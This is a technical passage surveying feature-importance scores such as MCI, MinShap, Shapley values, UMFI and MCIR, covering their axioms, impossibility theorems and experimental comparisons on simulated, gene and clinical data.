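$$\mathrm{MinShap}(f) = \min_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{f\}} \bigl[\nu(S \cup \{f\}) - \nu(S)\bigr]$$

MCI takes the largest of these gains, so it is positive if f helps in at least one context, while MinShap is positive only if f helps in every context.

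MinShap is the largest score that satisfies the reverse of both of Catav and colleagues' main axioms, just as MCI is the smallest score that satisfies the originals. Under the reversed axioms, a feature's score can never exceed its ablation score, and eliminating other features can never lower that score. If we eliminate every feature except f and those in a set S, the score of f is then at most its gain when added to S. Its score before the elimination was no higher, so the same bound applies. This holds for every S, so the score is at most MinShap, which itself satisfies both reversed axioms.

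Zheng and Raskutti illustrate their score with a causal chain, X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y. X₁ has variance 1, and each later variable equals the one before it plus independent noise with variance 1. In explained variance, X₁ alone is worth 1, X₂ alone 2 and X₃ alone 3. A feature adds nothing once a later one in the chain is present. The gains in each order are:

| Order | Gain from X₁ | Gain from X₂ | Gain from X₃ |
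|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₃, X₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X₂, X₁, X₃ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₂, X₃, X₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₃, X₁, X₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X₃, X₂, X₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Smallest (MinShap) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| Largest (MCI) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

MinShap selects only X₃, which is all that a model needs. The ablation scores are also 0, 0 and 1, so they give the same result here. Zheng and Raskutti argue for calculating the minimum anyway, because an estimated ablation score depends on a single comparison and can be unstable when features are correlated, while MinShap evaluates the feature in many contexts.

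They compared the methods on simulated data with 20 features and 3,000 samples. The ablation method tended to select irrelevant features. In one setting, the feature sets it selected in different simulations had an average overlap of 0.71, where 1 means identical sets, compared with 0.98 for MinShap. Repeating the ablation method on many subsamples and keeping the features it selected most often closed the gap in that setting, but took much longer.

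Noise biases the minimum downwards, just as it biases MCI upwards. Checking more orders therefore makes MinShap more likely to miss a feature that matters. Zheng and Raskutti offer a less strict test that requires evidence of a positive gain in only some of the orders.

### Where the minimum fails

MinShap is meant to be zero exactly when the ablation score is zero. Zheng and Raskutti prove this under null monotonicity, which means that if f adds nothing to a set S, it also adds nothing to any larger set. A single gain of zero then implies that f adds nothing to the full set of other features, so the ablation score is zero. Conversely, if the ablation score is zero, so is MinShap, because the ablation score is one of the gains.

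They argue that null monotonicity follows from faithfulness and the assumption that the outcome does not cause any of the features. Their proof considers only colliders that the outcome points into, but another cause of the collider can have the same effect.

In the earlier cancer example, gum chewing is a collider between smoking and earache, and cancer causes nothing. Earache adds 0 alone and 1/2 once gum chewing is included, so null monotonicity fails. If the data omit smoking, the main result also fails, because earache has a MinShap of 0 and an ablation score of 1/2. The example sets cancer equal to smoking, which strictly violates faithfulness, but adding independent noise to cancer fixes this without changing either gain.

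Recording smoking restores the main result, because earache adds nothing once smoking and gum chewing are both known. Null monotonicity still fails, since earache adds 0 to the empty set and 1/2 to gum chewing. More generally, suppose the data include every common cause and the outcome causes none of the features. Under faithfulness, each direct cause of the outcome then adds information in every context, and every other feature adds nothing once the direct causes are known. MinShap and the ablation score are therefore zero for the same features.

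Even then, the minimum can be too small to detect. In the earlier XOR example with slightly biased bits, each input adds almost a full bit of information when the other is known but almost none alone, and MinShap takes the smaller gain. The simulation with an overlap of 0.98 does not fully test this weakness. Its outcome includes the product of X₃ and X₄, but these features have a correlation of 0.5, so each also predicts the outcome alone. If they were independent, each would have a MinShap of zero.

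### Collapsing copies into one feature

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, published in February 2026 by Poushali Sengupta and colleagues, proposes a redundancy-collapse axiom for explanations of single predictions. It starts with a feature x_i and a noisy copy of it:

$$x_j = \alpha x_i + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,Z$$

where Z is independent noise. The analyst calculates the scores with both features present and deletes the score of x_j. She then merges the two features into one and calculates the scores again. As α approaches 1 and the copy becomes exact, the difference between the two lists of scores must shrink to zero.

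Sengupta and colleagues criticise mutual information and HSIC, another measure of statistical dependence, for inflating scores as copies become more exact. But their axiom allows full credit for each copy. If x_i scores 1 when a copy is present and the merged feature also scores 1, the two lists agree. They acknowledge in a footnote that the merging step does not affect mutual information or HSIC.

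The axiom instead rules out giving both copies zero, because x_i would then score zero beside its copy while the merged feature scored above zero. In this respect it resembles duplication invariance and conflicts with the minimal axiom. An appendix restates the requirement as equal scores for copies, which is duplication symmetry. Full credit, half credit and no credit for each copy all satisfy that version.

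The same team's *MCIR* describes a score that does deny credit for shared information. For each feature X_i, the analyst selects a small neighbourhood Φ of features that are strongly related to it. Let Q be the output of the model she wants to explain. The score is

$$\mathrm{MCIR}(X_i) = \frac{2\,I(Q; X_i \mid \Phi)}{I(Q; X_i \mid \Phi) + I(Q; \Phi, X_i)}$$

The numerator contains the information that X_i adds to its neighbours. The second term in the denominator is the information that X_i and its neighbours provide together, which is at least as large. The score therefore lies between 0 and 1, and is zero when the neighbours already supply all the information about Q that X_i provides.

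Suppose X₁, X₂ and X₃ are normal features with variance 1, where X₁ and X₂ have correlation α and X₃ is independent of both. Q is X₁ plus half of X₃ plus noise with variance 0.25. If X₁ is the only neighbour of X₂, X₂ scores zero at every α because it adds no information about Q to what X₁ provides. If X₂ is the only neighbour of X₁, X₁ scores 0.91 when α is 0.5, 0.45 when α is 0.9, and 0.07 when α is 0.99. At α = 1 both features score zero, although together they still provide the same information about Q.

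Sengupta and colleagues note that an analyst cannot tell from statistical dependence alone which of two identical features is the original and which is the copy. The analyst can score the pair as a group, or use outside knowledge to condition the copy on the original but not the original on the copy. The second approach would also satisfy the redundancy-collapse axiom, since the original would keep its score.

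Another drawback of MCIR for ranking is that it measures the share of local information that a feature adds rather than the amount. A feature that provides 0.01 bits scores 1 if its neighbours provide no information, while a feature that adds 0.5 bits to neighbours that already provide 0.5 bits scores only 0.67.

Giving credit to proxies does not necessarily make a ranking less useful for finding what a model relies on. On simulated household energy data, Shapley effects (Shapley values of explained variance) gave 66% of the credit to proxy features, while MCIR gave them about 1%. Sengupta and colleagues then removed features from the model in order of importance, and performance fell at a similar rate under both rankings (0.68 for Shapley effects and 0.66 for MCIR, where a higher score means a faster fall).

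### Ranking genes

For a scientist ranking genes, the case for the minimal axiom is strongest when laboratory tests are expensive. A gene that merely varies with a disease gene should score zero once both are in the data, while MCI may rank the two close together. Conditional independence tests can also limit the number of false leads.

But a gene with a score of zero can still affect the disease. Suppose three genes affect a disease through the causal chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y. MinShap and the ablation score reject X₁ and X₂, although changing either would change the disease. X₁ might be the only one of the three that a drug can act on. MCI keeps all three genes on the list.

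Near-copies are also a problem because each has an ablation score close to zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest removing features in groups. The scientist starts with one gene, repeatedly adds the gene most correlated with it, and records how much predictive power the model loses without the whole group each time. If the loss jumps when a second gene joins, the pair matters even though the model can do without either gene alone. She could use MCI to list candidates and then group removal to find which are interchangeable.

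### Choosing inputs

The opposing view is more convincing for an analyst choosing inputs. In the chain, she needs only X₃, and neither the Shapley value nor MCI shows that X₁ and X₂ are unnecessary.

She still cannot drop every feature with an ablation score of zero at the same time, because if f and g are copies, dropping both loses the information they share. She has to remove one, recalculate the scores, and then decide about the other. Reyero Lobo and colleagues add that if she only wants a small model that predicts well, predictive performance matters more than guarantees about each selected feature.

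### Attributing behaviour to parts of a network

Zheng and Raskutti extend MinShap to the internal parts of neural networks. These can be attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, or the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe the first network's internal activity using a few active features at a time. The value of a set of parts is the network's average output when all other parts are set to zero. The gain from a part is how much restoring it changes that average.

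They expect null monotonicity to hold approximately when parts contribute almost additively or work independently, and warn that it can fail when parts interact or are strongly redundant. Suppose a later attention head acts only on information written by an earlier one, and the behaviour requires both. Restoring either head alone has no effect, so both have a MinShap of zero, although removing either one from the full network stops the behaviour. The value function causes another problem, because restoring a part can lower the average output. Gains can therefore be negative, and the minimum can be negative even when the part makes no difference to the full network.

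Suppose instead that either of two heads can produce the behaviour without the other. Both have ablation and MinShap scores of zero, while MCI gives full credit to each. A researcher looking for the smallest set of parts that reproduces the behaviour needs only one of these heads, but if she wants to stop the behaviour, she has to find and disable both.

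## Single predictions against averages, and models against data

Every score discussed so far describes a feature's importance across a population. A doctor may instead want to know which characteristics of a particular patient explain that patient's stroke. Catav and colleagues call questions about a population global and questions about a single case local. Either kind can concern a model or the data. The rejected loan applicant mentioned earlier has a local question about a model, while a patient who wants to locate a tumour on a CT scan has one about the data.

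Harel and colleagues found no existing score for the patient's kind of question. They hoped to derive one by requiring scores for the different settings to agree, but they proved that two such requirements conflict with properties researchers already expect of importance scores.

### Averaging over cases

Let νₓ(S) be the local value of a feature set S, meaning its value for a single case x. The first requirement is that the global value of every set is the average of its local values, and the global importance of every feature is the average of its local importances. Harel and colleagues motivate this with a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay. It would be confusing if age were crucial overall but irrelevant for every borrower.

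MCI cannot meet this requirement. The counterexample has two equally common cases:

| Known features | Case 0 | Case 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| f1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

In case 0, f0 adds nothing alone and 1 to f1, while f1 adds 1 alone and 2 to f0, so their MCI scores are 1 and 2. In case 1, each feature adds 1 alone and nothing to the other, so both score 1. Averaged over the two cases, the scores are 1 for f0 and 1.5 for f1. But if the values are averaged before scoring, f0 adds 0.5 and f1 adds 1, whether alone or with the other feature, so their MCI scores are 0.5 and 1.

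The scores differ because MCI can choose a different context for each case. f0 does best after f1 in case 0 and alone in case 1, but the global score has to use one context for both. In general,

$$\max_S \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nu_x(S\cup\{f\})-\nu_x(S)\bigr] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_S \bigl(\nu_x(S\cup\{f\})-\nu_x(S)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

and the two sides are equal only if some context is best for practically every case.

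Harel and colleagues also prove a version that allows different rules for local and global scores. It assumes that a population could consist of identical cases. The average score in such a population is the score of any one case, so the two rules must agree.

The conflict also arises with values calculated from real probabilities. In the AND-OR example, let νₓ(S) be log₂ of p(y | x_S)/p(y), where y is the outcome that occurred and x_S contains the case's values for the features in S. The average of νₓ(S) over all cases is the mutual information between the outcome and the features in S. The global MCI of f1 is 0.75 bits, but its average local MCI is 0.83. For f2 and f3, the global MCI is 0.25 bits each and the average local MCI is 0.39.

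### How much the first theorem rules out

If age has a positive global MCI, its average local MCI is at least as high, so age must matter for some borrowers. If a feature has a global MCI of zero, with ν measured in bits or as explained variance, knowing the feature never changes the best prediction, so it adds nothing for any case. The same features therefore matter under local and global MCI, and only the sizes of their scores can differ.

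The theorem also depends on the minimalism axiom. Without it, an analyst could use the earlier rule that adds up a feature's gains over all sets of the other features. This rule also satisfies the averaging requirement, because it only adds and subtracts values. But its scores can change when a feature is copied. In the AND-OR example, adding a copy of f1 raises the score of f2 from 0.61 to 1.42, because there are now more sets of features to which f2 can add information.

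Any score that is a fixed weighted sum of the values of feature sets satisfies the requirement. The bivariate, ablation and Shapley scores are all such sums, and each gives 0.5 and 1 in the counterexample, whether one averages before or after scoring. Covert and colleagues use this property to show that their global Shapley scores are averages of Shapley values for the loss on each case. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, start from the ablation score instead. They calculate how much each case's prediction worsens without a feature, group cases with similar results, and give every case its group's average.

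An analyst can also break down a global MCI score by case if she keeps the best global context fixed. In the AND-OR example, f2 adds most when f1 and f3 are known. It then adds 1 bit in cases with f1 = 1 and f3 = 0, which make up a quarter of the population, and nothing in the others, so the average is 0.25 bits. The theorem does not exclude this breakdown, because the breakdown uses information about the whole population to score each case. But the case scores are ambiguous when contexts tie for best. In the counterexample, f0 could score 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, or the reverse.

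### The trouble with local values

The requirement that local values average to global ones excludes SHAP, a popular way of explaining single predictions. SHAP applies the Shapley value to a model's expected output given only the features in a set S. If the expectation accounts for how the features depend on each other, its average over all cases is the model's mean output, whichever features S contains. Subtracting the mean leaves every global value at zero.

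Positive and negative SHAP scores therefore cancel when an analyst averages them. Chen and colleagues avoided this in their gene study by averaging the scores' absolute sizes. Another solution is to use different values for single predictions and for global importance. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes SHAP's prediction values from two kinds of global value. The first is the variance of the model's restricted predictions, which is their average squared distance from the mean over all cases. The second is their average loss over all cases, with the sign reversed.

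Satisfying the averaging requirement does not guarantee a good local explanation. Amoukou and Brunel describe a model that uses X₃ only when X₆ is positive. Suppose the features are independent and X₆ is positive half the time. When X₆ is negative, X₃ has no effect on the output, but SHAP still gives X₃ a quarter of the credit it would get if the model always used it. This is because X₃ comes before X₆ in half of all orders, and in those orders X₆ is still treated as having a 50% chance of being positive when X₃ is added.

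### A perfect model and its data

The second theorem concerns models that predict every outcome correctly. Harel and colleagues combine three properties:

- Data-model consistency: if a model predicts the data perfectly, each feature has the same score for the model as for the data.
- Dummy feature: if changing a feature never changes the model's output, the feature scores zero for that model.
- Triviality: if a set of features has a nonzero value, at least one feature in it has a nonzero score. A feature with a nonzero score must also change the value of some set.

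Unlike the dummy axiom, the dummy-feature property applies to any feature that a particular model ignores, even one that predicts the outcome well.

The proof uses two identical features, f0 and f1, that determine the outcome:

1. Build one model that uses only f0 and another that uses only f1. Both predict perfectly.
2. The first model ignores f1, so f1 scores zero for that model. By data-model consistency, f1 also scores zero for the data.
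3. The second model ignores f0, so by the same argument f0 scores zero for the data. Neither model uses any other feature, so every feature scores zero.
4. By triviality, every set of features has a value of zero for the data.

The only way to avoid the conflict is to use a value function that is zero everywhere. But f0 alone predicts the outcome perfectly, so a function that assigns it zero does not measure predictive power.

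This can also happen without exact copies. In the parity example, where Z = X₁ XOR X₂ and Y = X₁, one perfect model uses only X₁ and another uses only X₂ and Z. Together they force all three scores to zero.

### Which property to give up

Known scores satisfy any two of the three properties in the example with copies. They differ in how they handle a feature that is missing from the model's input. Conditional averaging fills it in using what the known features reveal about it, while marginal averaging ignores that information. As shares of the total value, the scores of f0 and f1 are:

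| Score | Data | Model using f0 | Model using f1 | Property that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, conditional averaging | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | Dummy feature |
| Ablation, conditional averaging | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Triviality |
| Shapley, marginal averaging | ½, ½ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Data-model consistency |

Whether SHAP satisfies triviality and the dummy-feature property depends on the version, though Harel and colleagues present both as consequences of SHAP. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give an example in which a model outputs y² and ignores x. Almost always x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, so the mean output is about 2.5. In one very rare case both are 5 and the output is 25. Knowing that either feature is 5 identifies this case, so conditional SHAP divides the difference from the mean, 22.5, equally between x and y. Sundararajan and Najmi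 object that someone auditing a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a forbidden feature.

Chen and colleagues conclude that giving zero importance to every unused feature is not always desirable. They trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional Shapley values also gave importance to body mass index, which was not an input but is correlated with the inputs. An auditor could use such a score to notice that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature.

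Triviality can fail for SHAP too, because local contributions can cancel, as Amoukou and Brunel warn. Suppose a model receives two independent fair bits and outputs −4 if neither is 1, 2 if exactly one is, and 0 if both are. The mean output is 0. When both bits are 1, learning either one first raises the expected output to 1, and learning the other lowers it back to 0. Each bit therefore scores zero, although each has a value of 1 alone. The theorem still applies to SHAP, because efficiency can replace triviality in the proof. If every feature scores zero on every input, the scores always sum to zero, so the model's output always equals its mean.

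Data-model consistency is the easiest of the three to give up. Suppose the two features are height in centimetres and height in inches, and each model uses one of them. The models make identical predictions on all the original data, but if the software that records inches breaks, only the model that uses inches fails. An engineer therefore needs scores that distinguish the models, but a scientist studying how height affects health has no reason to prefer either unit.

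Perfect accuracy determines a model's output only for combinations of features that occur in the data. No one is both 180 centimetres and 60 inches tall, so two perfect models can give different outputs for that combination. If every combination could occur, there would be only one perfect model, and the proof would fail at its first step. The theorem therefore supports the claim that explaining a model differs from explaining the data more than it supports the claim that importance itself is incoherent. It still matters to scientists who use a model as a stand-in for nature, because even a perfect fit does not justify treating the model's importance scores as facts about the data.

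### Lasso and ridge regression

Harel and colleagues illustrate the problem by fitting two kinds of linear regression to data with two identical features. Both methods penalise large coefficients, the numbers by which a linear model multiplies its features. The lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values, and ridge regression penalises the sum of their squares.

Suppose the coefficients of the two copies must add up to 1. Ridge regression splits them equally, because the penalty is then ¼ + ¼ = ½, compared with 1 if everything is on one copy. The lasso penalty is 1 in both cases. Zou and Hastie (2005) prove in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* that any split between the copies is equally good for the lasso, as long as neither coefficient changes sign, so the algorithm determines which split the analyst sees. Harel and colleagues write that the lasso gives all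 the importance to one copy, but this is only one possibility.

All these splits make the same predictions. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) proves this for every set of tied lasso solutions, whether or not copies cause the tie. In one of its examples, two algorithms solved the same lasso problem and one selected a feature that the other left out. With continuously distributed features, the solution is almost always unique, so ties mainly affect discrete or processed features. But a unique solution can still favour one of two near-copies for accidental reasons.

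The theorem does not strictly cover these regressions, because their penalties shrink the coefficients and make the predictions slightly wrong. If Y equals a feature with variance 1, a lasso whose coefficients total 0.9 predicts 0.9Y, and so does a ridge regression with a coefficient of 0.45 on each copy. The scores differ even though the predictions agree, and weakening the penalties brings both models' predictions arbitrarily close to Y.

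An analyst who wants a model's scores to reflect the data can choose a model that spreads credit across redundant features. Zou and Hastie's elastic net combines the lasso and ridge penalties and gives identical features equal coefficients. In Chen and colleagues' simulation of drug response, Shapley values that credit only the features a model uses recovered more of the true genes from an elastic net than from a lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional Shapley values for the lasso took six hours.

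### Reporting on many models

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) extends the argument from identical scores to rankings, and from perfect models to any models that disagree. If one model relies more on f0 and another relies more on f1, no single ranking can place one feature above the other and match both models. The paper's computer-checked proof does not require triviality or the dummy-feature property.

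Caraker and colleagues found unstable importance scores in 68% of 77 public data sets. They recommend averaging the scores of separately trained models and accepting ties between interchangeable features. They report that rankings flip less than 1% of the time when they average scores from at least 25 models. The average describes what a type of model tends to learn, so an engineer checking one deployed model still needs that model's own scores.

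Analysts can instead report the range or distribution of a feature's importance across all near-optimal models, using methods described in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025). For two copies of a feature, the lasso solutions form such a range, with each copy's coefficient running from zero to the full amount. A copy's ablation, Shapley and MCI scores correspond to the bottom, middle and top of this range.

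## What experiments with added features show

Analysts have to estimate predictive power, so proofs alone don't settle how each score responds to an added feature. Experiments help measure how large the effects are and how much estimation error distorts them. To show that a score is right, experimenters must first decide what the right answer is, and they have done this in different ways.

### Copies and near-copies

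Catav and colleagues drew three independent normal variables A, B and C and set Y = 3A + 2B + C. The features were slightly noisy copies of these variables. With one copy of each, MCI and the Shapley value both ranked the features correctly. So did SAGE, a Shapley-based score by Covert and colleagues that uses one trained model instead of retraining it for every subset. With 12 copies of A, 4 of B and 1 of C, MCI kept the correct order, while the Shapley value and SAGE reversed it.

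The rank correlation with the true order was 0.68 for MCI and −0.68 for the other two. MCI's value is about the highest possible here. Even a flawless ordering would get only 0.686, because the true ranking has ties between copies of the same variable, estimated scores almost never tie, and this mismatch lowers the correlation.

The number of copies of each variable largely guaranteed this result. A accounts for 9 units of the variance of Y, B for 4 and C for 1. If the copies were exact, the Shapley value would split these amounts equally, giving 9/12 = 0.75 to each copy of A and 1 to each of the others. This is why the copies of A came last and B and C nearly tied. The bivariate score did as well as MCI because the variables don't interact. The experiment is therefore evidence against fixed totals, but it doesn't support taking the largest gain.

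In their 2020 preprint, Catav and colleagues also added three exact copies of the top-ranked feature to each of seven real data sets. Under the Shapley value, the gene that had been third in the breast cancer data replaced the top gene. The top feature also fell in the heart disease and wine data, but in the other four data sets its lead was large enough to keep it first. MCI scores barely moved, though they were less steady lower down the lists. MCI's full ranking of the 11 wine features changed more than the Shapley ranking did (a distance of 0.18 against 0.05, where 0 means no change). Exact MCI scores would not have changed, so these shifts come from estimation error.

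Janssen and colleagues tested the effect of adding a near-copy, using Y = X₁ + X₂, where X₃ is X₁ plus slight noise and X₄ is unrelated to everything. If a near-copy barely changes the scores, X₁ and X₂ should score about equally. They did under UMFI with regression, but X₂ scored slightly higher under MCI and under UMFI with optimal transport. The ablation score gave X₁ and X₃ almost no importance. MCI usually gave X₄ more than 5% of the total, while UMFI gave it close to zero. When the experimenters replaced random forests with a similar tree-based learner, X₄'s share under MCI fell below 5% and UMFI with optimal transport became the more accurate of the two UMFI versions, so differences this small depend more on the learner than on the score.

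Later simulations show the same weakness in the ablation score. In *Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Symbolic Regression* (2026), two correlated features carry the strongest signal, yet both have lower ablation scores than a weaker feature that is uncorrelated with them. Du and colleagues simulated a nonlinear outcome with two equally important correlated features and found that the Shapley value and most versions of the ablation score substantially underestimated the importance of both.

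### Features that work together

A harder test for MCI combines copies with an interaction. Catav and colleagues drew six independent variables between −1 and 1, and let Y be the sign of f1·f2·f3. Predicting Y requires all three, so the bivariate score gave every feature zero. The other methods found the three relevant features and scored them about equally. The data contained f1 only in a slightly noisy version. When the experimenters added two more noisy versions, MCI was the only method that did not lower the importance of f1. It also identified f2 and f3 as the best context for each version.

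The Shapley value must fall sharply in this design. With three exact copies of f1, a copy adds something only if f2 and f3 come before it and both other copies come after it. This happens in 1 of 30 orders, so each copy's share drops from 33% to 3%, while f2 and f3 rise to 45% each. This test is better evidence for MCI than the one with A, B and C, because the bivariate score fails here too.

MCI did worse when the interacting features were themselves correlated. In the simulation by Janssen and colleagues with two correlated pairs, the outcome was

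$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + \mathrm{sign}(X_1X_2) + X_3 + X_4$$

where each feature has variance 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with its partner. Both versions of UMFI ranked X₁ and X₂ above X₃ and X₄, which MCI did not. The supplement to the paper shows that the ablation score also ranked the interacting pair higher, by a wider margin than UMFI did. Exact calculation, with explained variance as ν, gives the same pattern:

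| Score | X₁ and X₂, each | X₃ and X₄, each | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bivariate | 4.55 | 4.50 | 1.01 |
| Ablation | 2.34 | 1.50 | 1.56 |
| Shapley | 3.44 | 3.00 | 1.15 |
| MCI | 4.55 | 4.50 | 1.01 |
| UMFI (regression) | 5.29 | 4.50 | 1.18 |

MCI equals the bivariate score here, so it misses nearly all of the joint effect. UMFI does better, but the Shapley value does almost as well. Ablation would be the best choice if only this test mattered.

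### Breast cancer genes

Both groups also scored genes in the breast cancer data, which cover four subtypes of the disease. Catav and colleagues took 10 genes that earlier research had linked to the disease and 40 chosen at random, and checked whether each score ranked the 10 linked genes first. Their quality measure gives more weight to linked genes the higher they rank. For the top three genes, it was 1.00 for MCI and the bivariate score, 0.77 for the Shapley value and SAGE, and 0.30 for ablation.

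These figures exaggerate how much the best methods differ. Converted back into counts of known genes, they are:

| Score | In the top 3 | In the top 5 | In the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCI | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Bivariate | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Shapley | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| SAGE | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Ablation | 1 | 1 | 3 |

MCI and the Shapley value each placed seven known genes in the top ten. MCI led the bivariate score only further down the ranking, with a quality of 0.88 against 0.82 for the top 20. Even that lead is uncertain, because MCI's top-20 quality ranged from 0.83 to 0.93 when Catav and colleagues repeated the calculation with five random seeds. They suggest that the bivariate score did well because the genes had no strong interactions that their logistic regression model could detect. If so, these data cannot show MCI's main advantage.

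Many of the 40 random genes also probably carry information about the cancer subtype, although the first experiment counted it as a mistake to rank them highly. When Janssen and colleagues later scored the same 50 genes, UMFI with regression gave only 14 of them a median score of zero. After they shuffled the values of the 40 random genes among patients, which destroys any real association, it gave 39 a median score of zero.

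In a second experiment, Catav and colleagues kept the 10 known genes and drew five different sets of 40 others, none strongly correlated with the known genes. They then compared how each score ordered the 10 known genes across the five data sets, which does not require knowing which genes are wrong answers. The average share of pairs that changed order was 0.03 for MCI, 0.23 for the Shapley value, 0.28 for SAGE and 0.34 for ablation. Out of 45 pairs, that is one or two for MCI, about ten for the Shapley value and about fifteen for ablation.

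This is the strongest practical result in favour of MCI, since biologists often have to choose which genes to include and would not want their ranking to depend on that choice. But stability is easy to achieve. The bivariate score, which the experimenters left out of this comparison, rates each gene without considering the others, so adding genes cannot change the order of those already included.

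### Blood tests and mortality

The elimination axiom matters most when someone adds related measurements to real data. Catav and colleagues predicted deaths among 7,889 hospital patients with bloodstream infections from 20 features, including red blood cell count. They scored the features with and without five related blood measures, such as haemoglobin and haematocrit. Adding these measures multiplied the score of red cell count by 1.32 under MCI, 0.54 under the Shapley value and 0.53 under SAGE. The feature rose one place in the MCI ranking but fell one place in the Shapley ranking and two in the SAGE ranking.

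SAGE also scored haemoglobin near zero and average haemoglobin per cell below zero. The experimenters find this clinically troubling, although they note that both quantities can be derived from other columns. Someone who wants to credit features only for their unique information would accept a score near zero.

Nobody knows the correct importance of red cell count, so the experiment cannot show that 1.32 is better than 0.54. Exact MCI scores cannot fall when features are added, so the direction was largely predictable. The factors also depend on the experimenters' choice to rescale each list of scores to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them.

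The increase may come from the effect that makes MCI violate redundancy invariance. Haematocrit, the share of blood volume taken up by red cells, equals the red cell count times the average cell volume. A model that has only the average cell volume can therefore use the count to work out haematocrit. Average cell volume was among the five added measures, so adding it gave the count a new use.

### Features unrelated to the outcome

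Janssen and colleagues built a simulation with the same structure as the earache example. An unrecorded variable S causes the outcome and also affects X₃. X₁ causes X₂, and X₂ affects X₃ but has no link to the outcome. The outcome causes X₄. MCI gave more than half of the total importance to X₁ and X₂, and the ablation score gave a substantial amount to X₂. Both versions of UMFI gave X₁ and X₂ close to zero.

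More data would not have helped MCI, because even with ideal predictors it would give about half of the total to X₁ and X₂. The reason is the same as for the credit it gives to earaches. Someone who accepts the marginal contribution axiom would call the MCI scores correct. The simulation also shows that UMFI can come close to satisfying the blood relation axiom even when some of the variables aren't normal.

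The test with shuffled genes is fairer, because no axiom in dispute requires a positive score for a shuffled gene. Janssen and colleagues ran each method 200 times, on 500 patients at a time. They counted a gene as important if its median score was above zero:

| Method | Known genes above zero | Shuffled genes at zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCI | 10 of 10 | 0 of 40 | 0.20 |
| UMFI (regression) | 10 of 10 | 39 of 40 | 0.98 |
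| UMFI (optimal transport) | 10 of 10 | 31 of 40 | 0.82 |
| Ablation | 8 of 10 | 40 of 40 | 0.96 |

A rule that calls every gene important would get an accuracy of 0.20. To save time, Janssen and colleagues calculated MCI with contexts of at most two other genes, which still leaves 1,226 contexts per gene. The largest of 1,226 noisy estimates is almost certain to be above zero, so the result fits the upward bias of a maximum. It does not show that MCI ranks genes badly, and MCI ordered the known genes similarly to UMFI. An analyst could allow for the bias by also scoring shuffled genes and using their scores as the threshold for importance.

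The ablation result in the supplement weakens the case for UMFI. Ablation was more accurate than UMFI with optimal transport, the version that better removed the dependence between these genes. Janssen and colleagues object that the ablation scores were tiny compared with their variation between runs, and so hard to interpret.

UMFI scores also varied a lot between runs. The typical spread was 42% of the average score with regression and 29% with optimal transport, compared with 6.6% for MCI. Part of this gap comes from how the spread is measured, which is by dividing the average spread over all 50 genes by their average median score. That average score is small under UMFI because most genes have a median of zero, while noise inflates it under MCI.

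UMFI's speed partly makes up for the variation. In an hour, UMFI could process about 4,000 features with regression and 3,000 with optimal transport, while MCI with small contexts could process 130. For 50 genes, one calculation took about 2 seconds for ablation, 3 for UMFI and 205 for MCI. An analyst can therefore run UMFI many times and combine the results. After 5,000 runs, which took less than ten hours, both versions perfectly separated the known genes from the shuffled ones. All of these runs used the same 571 patients, though, so repetition cannot remove errors caused by which patients happened to be in the study.

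### Rivers

Janssen and colleagues also used UMFI on the river catchment data to find which features are related to average streamflow. Neither regression nor optimal transport fully removed the dependence between features in these data. Precipitation and aridity ranked highest, and soil and rock properties such as porosity ranked near the bottom, as in earlier hydrology studies.

This agreement is reassuring but is weak evidence for UMFI, because MCI led to the same broad conclusions and most people would guess that rainfall matters for rivers. The earlier studies cannot be used to check the harder question of how UMFI treats less obvious features after incomplete removal. For these data, Janssen and colleagues also divided the observations into groups of 30 instead of 150 in the optimal transport method, because this worked better. An analyst without earlier studies to compare with would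 find it harder to choose the group size.

### Comparing each score with its own target

Two newer studies evaluate each score by how well it estimates the quantity it is meant to measure. Neither includes MCI or UMFI, so the comparisons from 2021 and 2023 have not had a direct follow-up.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* uses ten correlated normal features and the outcome X₀ + 2X₁ − X₄² + X₇X₈. For a feature that does not appear in this formula, the bivariate and Shapley scores were positive. The ablation score was about zero whether estimated by retraining or from a fixed model, though retraining gave less stable results. One version of retraining that also splits the data varied so much that Reyero Lobo and colleagues left it out of a graph to keep the other results readable.

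They found the same division in bicycle rental data, where the year was important according to the bivariate and Shapley scores but not the ablation score. They conclude that the year is unimportant. But the version of these data that Ewald and colleagues used has another column that counts the days since data collection began, which determines the year. If that column was present here too, the year could predict rentals well and still have an ablation score of zero. The result would then illustrate the minimal axiom but not support it.

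Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, ran 48 simulated scenarios with known bivariate, ablation and Shapley scores. They compared older learners with two tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables and make predictions for a new one without further training. In the scenarios where features matter only in pairs, every true bivariate score is zero. The absolute values of the estimated scores summed to 0.07 times the variance of Y for TabPFN-3, the better foundation model, and to between 1.7 and 6.5 times that variance for three kinds of boosted trees.

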